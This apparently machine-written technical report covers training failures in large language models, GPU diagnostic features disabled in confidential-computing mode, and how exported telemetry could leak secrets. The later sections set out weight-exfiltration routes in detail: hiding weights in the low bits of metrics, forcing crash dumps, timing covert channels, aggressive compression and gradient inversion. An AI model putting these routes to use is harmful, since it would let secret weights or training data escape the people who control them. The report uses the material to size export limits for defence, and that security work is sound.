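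*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the loss of NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model diverged twice, meaning that it kept rising and did not recover. The first divergence came after about 8 trillion tokens. The model predicts the next token and the two after it, and the loss for the last of these started to spike before the main loss did. To save time, the engineers had begun adding up gradients for the output layer in a 16-bit format. The extra predictions contribute little to those gradients, and rounding erased their contribution. The engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint and to 32-bit sums, and training became stable again. Separate loss values for each prediction and a record of recent changes were enough to find the cause of this divergence.

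The second divergence came at about 16 trillion tokens, and nobody has explained it. The engineers found that they could avoid it by going back to 15 trillion tokens and lowering the learning rate from there, so they cut the planned run to 20 trillion. To find the cause, they studied tensors from the whole run. For each checkpoint, they measured how the experts shared 500 million tokens of data. In the first expert layer, the load on the busiest expert had risen from 4.8 times an even share to about 12 times. Activations in the early layers had started growing at about 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked at about 11 trillion. Neither proved to be the cause. The engineers had full access to plaintext, but they saved the run with an experiment that they judged by its loss curve. If they had tracked activation norms on a dashboard, they might have seen signs of trouble 5 trillion tokens in advance.

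### Errors in the code

Errors in the training code can be harder to notice than spikes, because the model may keep learning. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) mentions one in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The engineers used tensor parallelism, which splits a weight matrix into slices held by different ranks. After a trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than they expected, according to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025). They found that all the ranks had used the same random seed. The slices would therefore have started as copies of one another, when they should have had independent random values.

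The engineers fixed the error by adding each rank's number to the seed, but they had to restart the whole run. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) states that the finished model trained on 11 trillion tokens, so the first attempt had covered only about 9 percent of that. The first sign of the error was disappointing performance, which a few exported scores can show, but the cause was in the code. A small program could have caught the error before the first step by comparing the slices and reporting whether any matched.

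Tensor parallelism can also cause numerical errors in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. NVIDIA's *DTensor Tensor Parallel Accuracy Issue* identifies it as a significant source of these errors and warns that small deviations can grow from one update to the next.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes early runs in which the loss stopped improving and the router sent tokens to fewer and fewer experts. The engineers tried a lower learning rate and other changes, then added a small penalty to stabilise training, but a bug made the code use a weight of zero for the penalty instead of the configured value. If the program had logged the weight it was using, the engineers could have seen the mistake without looking at any tensor.

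The OLMo 2 developers had a problem with a similar penalty, which discourages large values in the model's output. They switched between two implementations that calculate the same penalty but produce different gradients, probably because of rounding, and the training curves moved apart. The developers saw no harm to the model, but as a precaution they discarded the new branch and retrained from where the curves had separated.

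Some alarming changes in metrics are harmless. When JetBrains moved its run from 32 servers to 16, a measure of how evenly the experts share the work dropped noticeably, though the training itself had hardly changed. Kojic and colleagues traced the drop to the code, which estimates the measure from a running average that resets each step. With fewer GPUs, each one processes more small batches before the reset. An engineer who saw only the exported curve could easily have mistaken the drop for a fault in the model.

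The code error that was hardest to find occurred during OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5, which its engineers discussed in a recorded conversation. According to Timewell's summary, they saw several different symptoms and suspected their own complicated GPU routines. All the symptoms came from a bug in torch.sum, PyTorch's basic function for adding up numbers, which the engineers had considered the least likely explanation. The function accessed the wrong memory on a rarely used code path, and only with certain data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* adds that the bug silently produced wrong results and took a great deal of work to isolate.

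Engineers could not have identified that function from a loss curve. Since the bug depended on the data, a test with random numbers might also have missed it. A reliable test would run each suspect function on real tensors and compare the result with that of a second implementation. The test needs plaintext as input, but its output can be just the name of the function whose results differ. OpenAI's engineers would still have had to think of testing torch.sum, unless a program tested every function.

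### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption comes from faulty hardware, so engineers will not find its cause in the code or the text. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compares training on healthy machines with training on machines known to be faulty. In its pre-training experiment, the researchers tracked the loss, the gradient norm, and how far the weights on each faulty machine differed from those on a healthy one.

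The loss was nearly identical on all the machines, but the weights on the faulty ones drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's. The weights drifted at about the same speed on most of the faulty machines, even though some produced far larger or more frequent errors than others. The researchers therefore think the speed depends more on how sensitive training is to small disturbances than on the errors themselves. If so, comparing weights after many steps can show that something went wrong, but not how badly a machine is damaged.

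The researchers also fine-tuned models, training finished models further on a specific task. On most faulty machines, the results were about as good as on healthy ones. The models disagreed with each other no more than models trained on the same data in different random orders. Most corruption may therefore do little harm, though there may be exceptions.

A corrupted number usually looks like any other, so it can't be recognized from its value alone, as an excessive temperature can. Detecting it requires repeating the calculation or comparing the result with the same calculation on another machine. Wang points out that standard hardware tests can miss such faults because some defects appear only with particular training inputs.

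His tool, SCOUT, compares the copies of the model that share each batch. They normally work on different text, so their results differ even when every GPU is working correctly. SCOUT therefore gives matching ranks the same input and random numbers, and has them repeat part of the calculation on the live model. Each rank condenses its result into a short signature, and SCOUT reports any rank whose signature differs from that of a strict majority. To limit the extra computation, it checks only some layers at a time. SCOUT needs enough copies for the majority to be meaningful. In the published set-ups that Wang lists, the number of copies ranges from 6 for a trillion-parameter model to 192 for a smaller one.

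SCOUT also marks a checkpoint as safe only after the replays have found no corruption, so that a restart does not load damaged weights. All these calculations require plaintext, but an operator needs to know only which rank to replace and which checkpoint to load. Approved software could do all this inside a TEE if the laboratory had built it in before the run or could get a new version approved.

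### Three groups of cases

The cases fall into three groups. In the first, engineers could find a cause or a remedy from their own code and scalars that the training program can report as it runs. In the second, someone had to run a new computation over weights, activations or data, but the result could be short. In the third, a person had to read the plaintext. Code does not count as plaintext here, since the engineers who wrote it can read it anyway.

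| Case | First sign | What engineers used next | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, repeated spikes | Loss | Earlier checkpoints | Scalars (cause unknown) |
| Kimi K2, growing logits | Largest logit, in a smaller model | Automatic limit | Scalars |
| Step 3.5 Flash, oversized expert outputs | Output size per expert | Cap on activations | Scalars |
| Step 3.5 Flash, optimizer rounding | Unrepeatable spikes | Simulations | Scalars |
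| Nemotron 3 Ultra, first divergence | Separate loss values | Record of code changes | Scalars |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, second divergence | Loss and gradient norm | Learning-rate tests, then tensors | Scalars (cause unknown) |
| Trinity Large, missing penalty | Flat loss, uneven expert load | Code | Scalars |
| SmolLM3, identical seeds | Weak performance | Code | Scalars |
| Mellum 2, periodic dips | Loss | Layout of the data files | Computation |
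| Chemistry models, lasting jumps | Loss | Weight matrices | Computation |
| GPT-4.5, summation bug | Several unrelated symptoms | Suspect functions | Computation |
| Silent data corruption | Often none in the loss | Comparison between machines | Computation |
| OLMo 2, repeated sequences | Loss and gradient norm | Training text | Reading |
| Mellum 2, low-variety sequences | Loss | Training text | Reading |

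Eight of the 14 cases belong to the first group, four to the second and two to the third. Some placements are debatable, especially that of GPT-4.5, because the published summaries don't specify which test finally exposed the bug. In both cases that required reading, people read training text, not weights or activations. Host exclusion would not have prevented any of these investigations. Staff exclusion would have stopped the two that required reading, but only if staff also could not see the dataset outside the TEE.

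These cases are not a representative sample. Almost all come from developers who released their weights and so had little reason to restrict what their own engineers could see. Engineers with full access open whatever is quickest, so they may have read a batch without needing to. Developers also prefer to publish faults that they solved, and a paper that introduces an optimizer or a monitoring system tends to describe the faults it fixes. Both habits make scalars look more effective than they are. Faults that no one noticed are missing, and silent data corruption is the kind most likely to go unnoticed. The laboratories with the most valuable weights have published the least, and GPT-4.5 is the only case here from a leading model whose weights are secret.

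## What confidential mode switches off: vendor documentation and measurement

The engineers in these cases could use every diagnostic feature of their GPUs. NVIDIA's confidential mode disables some of them, even for an engineer who has a shell in the virtual machine and can read every weight. Most of the disabled features measure timing and performance, so losing them hinders finding slow hardware or inefficient code more than it hinders finding numerical errors.

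### Counters and profilers

In full confidential mode, NVIDIA disables the GPU's hardware counters, which tally events such as executed instructions and memory accesses. Profilers use these counters to explain why a piece of GPU code is slow. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says NVIDIA disables them because an attacker could also use them to infer what the GPU is doing. This makes them a side channel, a way to learn a secret from the effects of a computation.

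Confidential mode disables the counters for everyone, including the tenant, here the laboratory renting the machine. NVIDIA offers three settings for the H100: off, on, and a development setting called DevTools. None of them lets software inside the virtual machine read the counters while keeping full protection against the host.

Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiler for individual GPU routines, depends on the counters. As of May 2026, NVIDIA's *Known Issues* ruled out profiling in "any Confidential Computing mode". Read literally, that includes DevTools mode, although Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as the mode for profiling.

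NVIDIA's statements about timelines of GPU activity also conflict. Nsight Systems draws these timelines from GPU data that the CUPTI library collects. PyTorch's profiler also gets its GPU data from CUPTI.

- In February 2024, NVIDIA (2024) listed both as supported with driver 550.54.15, without specifying a mode.
- In August 2025, in its notes for driver 580.65.06, NVIDIA (2025) excluded Nsight tools from Protected PCIe, the mode that lets eight Hopper GPUs share one confidential virtual machine.
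- Later that year, an operations guide from NVIDIA (2025) stated that firewalls block Nsight Systems in confidential mode.

NVIDIA's *Nsight Systems 2025.2.1* announcement promises improved support for confidential computing but gives no details.

The clearest evidence comes from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a June 2026 test on eight B200 GPUs. The test used driver 595.71.05, which NVIDIA's release notes date to April 28, 2026. Nsight Systems started normally, but its CUDA and CUPTI tracing turned off automatically to keep protected memory from leaking through the profiler. PyTorch's profiler would presumably lose the GPU part of its timeline too.

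NVIDIA's list of changes to CUPTI in CUDA 13.5, the latest version as of early December 2026, doesn't mention confidential computing. NVIDIA may have changed the restriction without announcing it, but a laboratory planning a run should assume that it still applies.

### Event timing

A CUDA event is a marker that a program places in the GPU's work queue. The time between two markers normally shows how long the work between them took. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed this measurement as unsupported in confidential mode, and NVIDIA's later guide calls it inaccurate. In the B200 test, it could return negative durations.

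The B200 study attributes this restriction to the risk of timing side channels, but security is probably not the whole reason. NVIDIA says it might enable the measurement in a future release, which would be odd if the measurement were inherently unsafe. A program on the GPU can also still read the GPU's own clock, which the study used instead. The new hardware timestamps for Blackwell, introduced with CUDA 12.8, are also unavailable in confidential set-ups, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for CUPTI. NVIDIA expects to remove this limitation, so at least some of the missing tools seem to be unfinished work.

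Bad timings can make a program slower as well as harder to diagnose. Some libraries time several versions of a GPU routine and use the fastest, but in confidential mode bad timings may lead them to choose a slower one. The researchers fixed this by making the library use the GPU's clock for timing.

Hang detection should be less affected, because PyTorch's watchdog only checks whether the GPU has passed a CUDA event, and NVIDIA's warnings concern the time between events. Finding a slow machine by adding up each rank's time in collectives is more vulnerable. Any tool that takes those times from CUDA events would need another clock.

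### Debuggers, dumps, logs and monitoring

The debugger cuda-gdb lets an engineer pause code on the GPU and read its variables. NVIDIA added support for confidential computing to it in CUDA 12.2, but only in DevTools mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode also disables JTAG, a hardware interface for debugging chips directly.

It is less clear whether GPU core dumps work. NVIDIA listed them as supported in February 2024, and its 2025 lists of unsupported features don't mention them. A dump contains plaintext, but the program writes it inside the virtual machine, where the tenant can already read the same memory, so the risk begins when the file leaves the virtual machine. Engineers would need to test dumps in full confidential mode on the driver they plan to use before relying on them.

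Error messages do reach the tenant. In *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user's driver failed to start with confidential mode on, but the log still gave an error code and the source file and line number of each failed check. Confidential mode also encrypts the contents of messages between the driver and the GPU's firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a set of slides on the system's security, notes that the data describing the message queue remains unencrypted. The host may therefore see signs of traffic without being able to read an error report. NVIDIA's 2024 and 2025 guides don't mention the firmware's own logs.

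Basic monitoring also continues inside the virtual machine. The B200 researchers could read power, utilization and memory use, and NVIDIA has added a function to its monitoring library, NVML, for querying protected memory. Fleet-monitoring software in the virtual machine should therefore keep most of its health readings but lose any it calculates from performance counters.

| Tool or signal | For an engineer inside the virtual machine, in full confidential mode | Version or date |
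|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Off | August 2025 |
| Nsight Compute | Unsupported | May 2026 |
| Nsight Systems and CUPTI | GPU tracing turns itself off | Driver 595.71.05, April 2026 |
| CUDA event timing | Inaccurate, sometimes negative | Driver 595.71.05, April 2026 |
| GPU debugger | DevTools mode only | CUDA 12.2 |
| GPU core dumps | Once listed as supported, current status unclear | Driver 550.54.15, February 2024 |
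| Driver errors | Available | Forum example, undated |
| Power, utilization and memory use | Available | Driver 595.71.05, April 2026 |

### Finding a slowdown without GPU traces

The B200 study, which mainly examines how much confidential mode slows down AI workloads, also shows that engineers can still locate delays without the usual profilers. The researchers advise others to expect only "host-side" profiling, meaning measurements on the processor that sends work to the GPU. In their set-up, that processor's software runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so the tenant can do this profiling without giving the data-centre operator access.

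For example, to find out which software encrypts the data that passes between processor and GPU, the researchers attached a probe to the decryption function of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and copied 8.25 gibibytes from the GPU. The probe counted 17,505 calls of about 517 kilobytes each, which matched the size of the staging buffers. This test required only the number and size of the calls.

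They also wrote a small test program that sends work to the GPU without any AI framework. In this test, launching one GPU routine took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A real model took 2.28 milliseconds longer per step, which equals the extra time for about 190 launches. The serving software makes about 185 launches per step, so the launches account for nearly the whole delay.

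In another test, turning on confidential mode lowered both utilization and power because the GPU was idle while it waited for data to be copied back to the processor. An operator who saw only the lower power might have suspected faulty hardware.

Timing individual launches still required more access, so the researchers turned on GPU debug mode. Debug mode slows the system down, so they used those runs only to find out where the time went, and measured speed separately. They could also repeat each workload on the same machine with confidential mode off. A laboratory can do this with a public model, but usually not with a secret model that has already run into trouble.

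### Faults that confidential mode adds

Encryption itself can crash a job. Every encrypted transfer uses a number that must never repeat under the same key, and NVIDIA says that in Protected PCIe mode the application crashes when these numbers run out. Replacing the key regularly is the usual precaution, but this mode did not support key replacement in August 2025, so the tenant had to restart the virtual machine. NVIDIA does not estimate how long a job can run before it crashes. In a training run that lasts months, an engineer would need to distinguish this failure from a problem with the model.

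Where key replacement is available, it causes pauses, because all work that uses the old key has to finish before the GPU accepts more. The application gets no indication of why it is waiting. NVIDIA added records of these pauses to CUPTI in CUDA 12.9 so that profilers can account for them. If CUPTI's tracing is off in full confidential mode, however, those records may be missing, and a single rank that pauses for a new key would look like a slow machine.

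The B200 study also reports that earlier programs could leave a GPU in a bad state, where it showed 100 percent utilization and drew more power but did less work. One early test put the overhead of confidential mode at 16 percent, when the true figure was 2 percent, so the researchers rebooted before every measurement. Rebooting is also a reasonable first response to a slow server in a confidential run, as long as engineers record the symptoms beforehand.

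### Debug modes

DevTools mode re-enables the performance counters while the driver still sends data through the same encrypted paths, so programs behave much as they would in production. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all encryption paths stay enabled, but the slide deck *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* lists the protections as off. Either way, NVIDIA does not treat a GPU in this mode as trustworthy, and states that such GPUs "will be clearly identified" and will fail attestation.

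Processors have debug modes too, but these mainly give access to someone outside the virtual machine. Whoever creates a confidential virtual machine using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP can set a debug flag that lets the host read its memory. Amazon Web Services' Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines without remote login, have a debug mode that lets the parent machine read the enclave's console output.

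| Debug mode | Access it opens | How attestation shows it |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DevTools | Performance counters and GPU debugger, for software in the virtual machine | The GPU's attestation fails |
| Intel TDX debug attribute | Virtual machine's memory and processor state, for the host | A flag in the signed report |
| AMD SEV-SNP debug policy | Virtual machine's memory, for the host | A flag in the signed report |
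| AWS Nitro Enclaves debug mode | Console output, for the parent machine | Zeros in place of the software measurements |

Attestation prevents anyone from secretly turning on a debug mode to read the weights. Before a key server releases the key to the encrypted weights, it can check the software version and confirm that the debug flags are off and the GPU is in full confidential mode. An administrator can start the machine in debug mode, but can't change the signed report to hide it.

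The key server has to make this check because the GPU does not in DevTools mode. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the tenant's software marks the GPU as ready, normally after attestation. DevTools mode sets this mark automatically, which NVIDIA lists as a known issue. A program that skips attestation could therefore load secret weights onto an unverified GPU.

Engineers also can't switch a stalled job to debug mode. The GPU changes mode only after a reset, which wipes its memory, and the processor's debug flag is fixed when the virtual machine starts. Engineers would have to restart the job in debug mode, and the key server would not release the real weights to it.

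Some faults will reappear under those conditions. ByteDance reproduced a hang from a defective GPU in a test with GPT-2, which it could have run in debug mode. Faults that depend on the data, like the summation bug in GPT-4.5's training, may not reappear without the real data. Faults that depend on timing may disappear because debug mode changes it.

A laboratory could write an exception into the key server's policy, for example one that releases a key to a debug machine if several people approve. Engineers could then investigate with the real checkpoint, but staff exclusion would no longer hold for that machine. If the processor's debug flag were on, host exclusion would not hold either.

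### When the virtual machine crashes

If an ordinary virtual machine crashes, the operator can save a copy of its memory from outside. The operator can't get a readable copy of a confidential virtual machine's memory this way, so software inside the machine has to save one.

Linux can save the contents of memory after a crash with a feature called kdump. It reserves some memory for a smaller copy of the kernel, the core of the operating system. If the main kernel crashes, this second kernel starts, reads what the first left in memory, and writes it to a disk or sends it over the network. It can read the protected memory because it runs in the same confidential virtual machine. However, some memory is shared with the host and must become private again before the second kernel can use it safely. Linux developers adapted the handover to do this for TDX and SEV-SNP in 2024.

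The resulting file may contain training text, parts of a checkpoint and encryption keys. Under host exclusion, the laboratory can encrypt the file before it leaves the virtual machine and let its engineers read it. Under staff exclusion, the approved software would have to extract something much smaller, such as the kernel's log or the call stack. The usual tool for processing these dumps, makedumpfile, can already leave out the memory of ordinary programs or save only the log.

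A kernel dump doesn't include the GPU's memory, and the second kernel probably can't recover it. The encryption keys for communicating with the GPU belong to the driver's session, and NVIDIA says the GPU accepts a new session only after a reset that erases its contents. Engineers who need the tensors therefore have to save them while the main system is still running.

### What only the host loses

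The data-centre operator loses access to much more than the tenant does. Servers have a separate management controller that technicians can use even when the main system has failed. It can normally report detailed information about each GPU, including performance counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode blocks every route to the tenant's data and limits the remaining routes to anonymous information about the GPU's health.

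The driver's error messages, which engineers rely on to diagnose most hardware failures, appear inside the virtual machine. When a provider assigns a whole GPU to a virtual machine, the driver normally runs there instead of on the host, whether or not confidential mode is on.

In a confidential training run, the operator may know that a card is unhealthy without knowing which error stopped the job, while the laboratory knows the error but can't replace the card. Under host exclusion, an engineer can forward the error code and the card's serial number. Under staff exclusion, the approved software has to send them, so someone must decide before the run which codes it may release.

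## How much exported telemetry can reveal: theory and attack experiments

Whoever approves a list of readings for release needs to know what those readings could reveal. Malicious code inside the trusted environment could leak weights by hiding them in messages that look routine. Readings that haven't been tampered with can also reveal secrets to someone who knows how to interpret them.

### The most a channel can carry

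An export channel can't leak more bits than it carries. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the example of a data centre. If only 10 gigabytes leave it, an attacker can't steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. The limit holds even if the attacker controls all the software in the trusted environment, as long as something outside that software counts the bytes.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and a thief is content with a copy at 4 bits per weight, which takes up 500 gigabytes. The training run uses 10,000 GPUs, and each GPU reports 100 metrics of four bytes every 10 seconds:

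10,000 × 100 × 4 bytes = 4 megabytes every 10 seconds, or about 34.6 gigabytes a day

This channel could carry the whole 500-gigabyte model in about 14 days. A single four-byte loss value every 10 seconds amounts to only about 35 kilobytes a day, so stealing the model that way would take almost 40,000 years. A dump of one GPU's memory is about 180 gigabytes, as much as five days of metrics from the entire cluster. An ordinary dump contains only that GPU's share of the model, but malicious code could fill the memory with other weights and then trigger a crash. Three such dumps could hold the whole model.

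A thief could take the weights in fewer than fourteen days by compressing them further. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that a stolen copy doesn't have to run efficiently straight away. They replaced small groups of weights with entries from a codebook, repeated the process on the remaining error, and later repaired the model with more training. This shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight, and its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by 1.6 percent. At that rate, a trillion weights take up 144 gigabytes. A thief could send them out through the metrics in about four days, and they would fit in a single GPU dump.

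The researchers suspect that larger models compress even better. They base this on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model match the originals, but they tested restored models of only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

Their formula for the duration of a theft, adapted here to telemetry, is:

T = (M × c) / (R × s)

M is the size of the model, c the fraction that remains after compression, R the amount of data exported per day, and s the share of that data the attacker can use without attracting attention. If monitoring has a probability p of catching the attacker each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With p at 1 percent, a 14-day theft succeeds 86 percent of the time, and a 58-day theft 56 percent. During training, the attacker also has to keep a hidden copy of one checkpoint until the theft is complete, because the live weights change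 at every step.

### Hiding data in ordinary readings

Steganography is hiding a message inside another that looks innocent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a steganographic scheme as a pair of methods, one that encodes the secret in the innocent message and one that recovers it.

In a training log, an attacker would hide data in the final digits of the metrics, which nobody reads. Altering the last 12 bits of a four-byte loss value near 2 changes it by less than 0.001, too little to see on a plot. If malicious code did this to every metric in the example, s would be 12/32 and sending the 500 gigabytes would take 39 days. *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (2025) applies the same idea to medical images. The attacker trains a model inside a protected data store and hides compressed images in the least significant bits of its weights before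 exporting it. If the model is too small, the attacker can add the images to the file as extra named entries.

Four restrictions make such hiding harder:

- **Fixed formats** specify the name, type and length of every field, which leaves no room for extra entries or free text. Apple, for example, lets its AI servers release only log fields that it has approved in advance. A fixed format doesn't make the numbers any smaller, but it does allow someone to calculate the most they could carry.
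- **Rounding** removes the low digits. A metric with 256 possible values needs 8 bits instead of 32.
- **Aggregation** replaces several readings with one. Averaging each metric over the eight GPUs in a server cuts the volume by a factor of eight.
- **Rate limits** cap the number of reports. One report per minute carries a sixth as much as one every 10 seconds. Proposals for SL5, the strictest security level for model weights, include a bandwidth limit of this kind.

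| What the cluster exports | Data per day | Time to carry 500 GB | Time at 1.15 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metrics per GPU every 10 seconds | 34.6 GB | 14 days | 4 days |
| The same, rounded to 8 bits | 8.6 GB | 58 days | 17 days |
| The same, once a minute | 5.8 GB | 87 days | 25 days |
| The same, averaged per server | 4.3 GB | 116 days | 33 days |
| Rounded, once a minute and averaged per server | 180 MB | 7.6 years | 2.2 years |
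| 100 averages for the whole cluster every 10 seconds | 3.5 MB | 396 years | 114 years |
| One loss value every 10 seconds | 35 KB | 40,000 years | 11,000 years |

Rounding, slower reporting and averaging per server together reduce the volume of telemetry by a factor of 192. Operators usually replace whole servers, so this should leave enough detail to find many faulty machines, although an average can hide a mild fault in one GPU. Averages over the whole cluster are much safer but can't show which machine to replace. The code that rounds and averages must be separate from the training program, because malicious code that calculates the average can send any number.

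Compression can also help the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that ordinary text compresses much better than weights, so a data centre could compress its legitimate output and set a tighter limit on outgoing traffic. The same should apply to metrics, because a GPU's temperature, for instance, barely changes from one report to the next.

These figures count only the contents of messages, but the timing of messages can carry data too. If malicious code can delay each report by one of 16 different amounts, it gains four extra bits per report. Sending reports on a fixed schedule prevents this. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a channel that uses only timing to pass data between two programs on separate GPUs. The sender used the NVLink connection to signal a 1 and left it idle to signal a 0, and the receiver detected the difference by timing its own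 transfers over the same link. On V100s, an older NVIDIA model, the channel carried about 70 kilobits per second, with 4.8 percent errors. That is roughly 760 megabytes a day, four times as much as the metrics carry under the three combined restrictions. The attack requires a second program on the same server, so a laboratory that rents whole servers can largely avoid it.

### Secrets that fit in a few bits

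The loss curve carries far too little data to leak the weights, but its 35 kilobytes a day could hold more than 5,000 words, more than enough to describe most algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

A single bit can reveal some secrets, such as whether a model uses a mixture of experts or whether a particular patient's record is in the training data. *NetEcho* (2025) cites a study in which the size and timing of encrypted packets revealed whether a service used speculative decoding, where a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

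If the laboratory stores the weights in encrypted form, anyone who has the key and a copy of the encrypted checkpoint can read the whole model. A typical key is 32 bytes long, the size of eight metrics in the example, so a bandwidth limit would not stop it from leaving. The program that writes telemetry should therefore have no access to the key.

### Storm-0558 and the missing crash dump

Microsoft never found a crash dump containing the signing key that hackers used against it in 2023, although the intrusion is often cited as a case in which a crash dump leaked a key. The hackers used the key, which Microsoft had created in 2016, to forge login tokens. In May and June 2023, they broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and says it operates from China.

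In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gave this account:

1. In April 2021, a system that signed login tokens crashed and produced a dump. The software was supposed to remove secrets from dumps, but a race condition, an error that depends on the exact timing of events, left the key in this one.
2. Microsoft's scans did not detect the key.
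3. The dump moved from an isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which had access to the internet.
4. The hackers took over the account of an engineer who could use that environment.

Microsoft no longer had logs that could prove the theft, but called this "the most probable mechanism".

In March 2024, Microsoft published a correction saying it had not found any dump that contained the key. The race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump could contain the key. Microsoft still thought it most likely that operational errors had let the key leave the secure environment and that the hackers had found it in a debugging environment.

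*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, is more critical. Microsoft told the panel in November 2023 that it had realized soon after publishing its account that it was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the account for another four months. Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses, including one that the hackers had a quantum computer, and still didn't know how or when they had obtained the key.

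The case therefore shows only that Microsoft considered it plausible that a crash dump leaked the key, not that one did. By its own account, Microsoft's rules at the time did not forbid moving dumps out of the secure environment, but they do now. The missing logs also matter for a confidential training run, because a laboratory that doesn't record everything that leaves may never find out how a secret escaped.

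### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much published statistics can reveal about any one record. The publisher adds random noise, so that every possible result would be almost as likely if someone removed or replaced that record. Formally, a procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results:

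Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The term δ (delta) allows for rare exceptions, and publishers normally choose a very small value for it. If δ is zero, one record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely when ε is 0.1, and about 148 times as likely when ε is 5.

The guarantee weakens with every release. If each of k releases has the same ε, the total is at most kε. A tighter formula, which adds a small δ′ to the total δ, is:

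ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

A 90-day run that publishes its loss every 10 seconds makes 777,600 releases. If each release has an ε of 0.001, the simple sum is 778, which offers no meaningful protection. The tighter formula gives about 5.4 when δ′ is one in a million.

An ε of 0.001 would also make the loss curve useless. Suppose each batch has 1,000 sequences and the program caps each sequence's loss at 10. Replacing one sequence can then change the average loss by at most 0.01. The standard method adds noise with an average size of 0.01/ε. With ε at 1, the noise is about 0.01 and engineers can still read the curve, but with ε at 0.001 the noise is about 10, which is more than the loss itself.

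Publishing hourly averages works better because there are fewer releases and each sequence has less influence on the result. With ε at 0.01, the noise is about 0.003 and the total ε over 90 days is about 2.7. Engineers would learn of a loss spike up to an hour late, so software inside the trusted environment would have to respond to it first.

Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it counts only the step in which the model trains on the sequence. The sequence also changes the weights, which affect every later loss value. To limit this effect, the laboratory would have to make training differentially private, usually by capping each example's gradient and adding noise before every update, which typically makes the model less accurate.

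Differential privacy protects neither weights nor algorithmic insights. The definition compares two runs of the same program on almost the same data. A program that prints the number of layers in the model gives the same result in both runs, so it meets the definition perfectly (ε = 0). A hospital could even publish all the weights of a model trained on patient records with differential privacy without violating any patient's privacy guarantee. The guarantee is also weaker for a fact that appears in many records, such as a passage that many documents quote.

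### Gradients, losses and routing

The most revealing attacks use gradients. Researchers study them mainly in federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model by sending gradients to a central server and keep their data to themselves. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) gives the basic method. The attacker knows the model and its weights, starts with a random batch B, and adjusts it to minimize

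D(∇L(B), ∇L(B*))

Here L is the loss, ∇L(B*) is the observed gradient of the real batch B*, and D measures the distance between the two gradients. When the distance is close to zero, B may be close to the real text.

Newer attacks exploit a layer's structure. If a layer multiplies its inputs X by weights W to produce Y, the gradient for W is Xᵀ times the gradient for Y. Each column of W's gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, so an attacker can check which words are consistent with it.

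*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) uses this structure to select likely words from the gradient of the model's first layer. It assembles the words into candidate sentences, calculates the gradient each would produce, and picks the few whose gradients together best match the observed one. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, its reconstructions of batches of 16 film reviews scored 76 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match in the right order. The best earlier method scored 32. *SOMP* still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews, on both GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

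Adding noise doesn't always stop an attack. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model after adding the kind of noise used in differential privacy. With noise up to a standard deviation of 0.001, its attack scored more than 70 percent on ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap of individual words, while an earlier attack failed almost completely. The result shows that weak noise is inadequate, but it doesn't show that differential privacy fails, because the standard deviation alone doesn't determine ε, the measure of privacy loss.

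Engineers normally export the gradient norm, a single number that can't reveal a batch of text. The danger comes from saving a gradient tensor for debugging. The GPT-J tensor that Li and Li used takes up only about 34 megabytes at two bytes per number. The danger also depends on when the tensor is saved. Before the ranks sum their gradients, one rank's gradient may reflect just a few sequences. After the sum, it reflects the whole batch, which in recent training runs contains at least 4 million tokens. Li and Li's largest batches contained at most 65,536, so an attack on the summed gradient would be far beyond anything these experiments tested.

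Loss values for individual texts reveal much less. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. For each attack, they used 128 reference models, some trained with the text and some without it, and checked which group's losses on the text were closer to the target model's.

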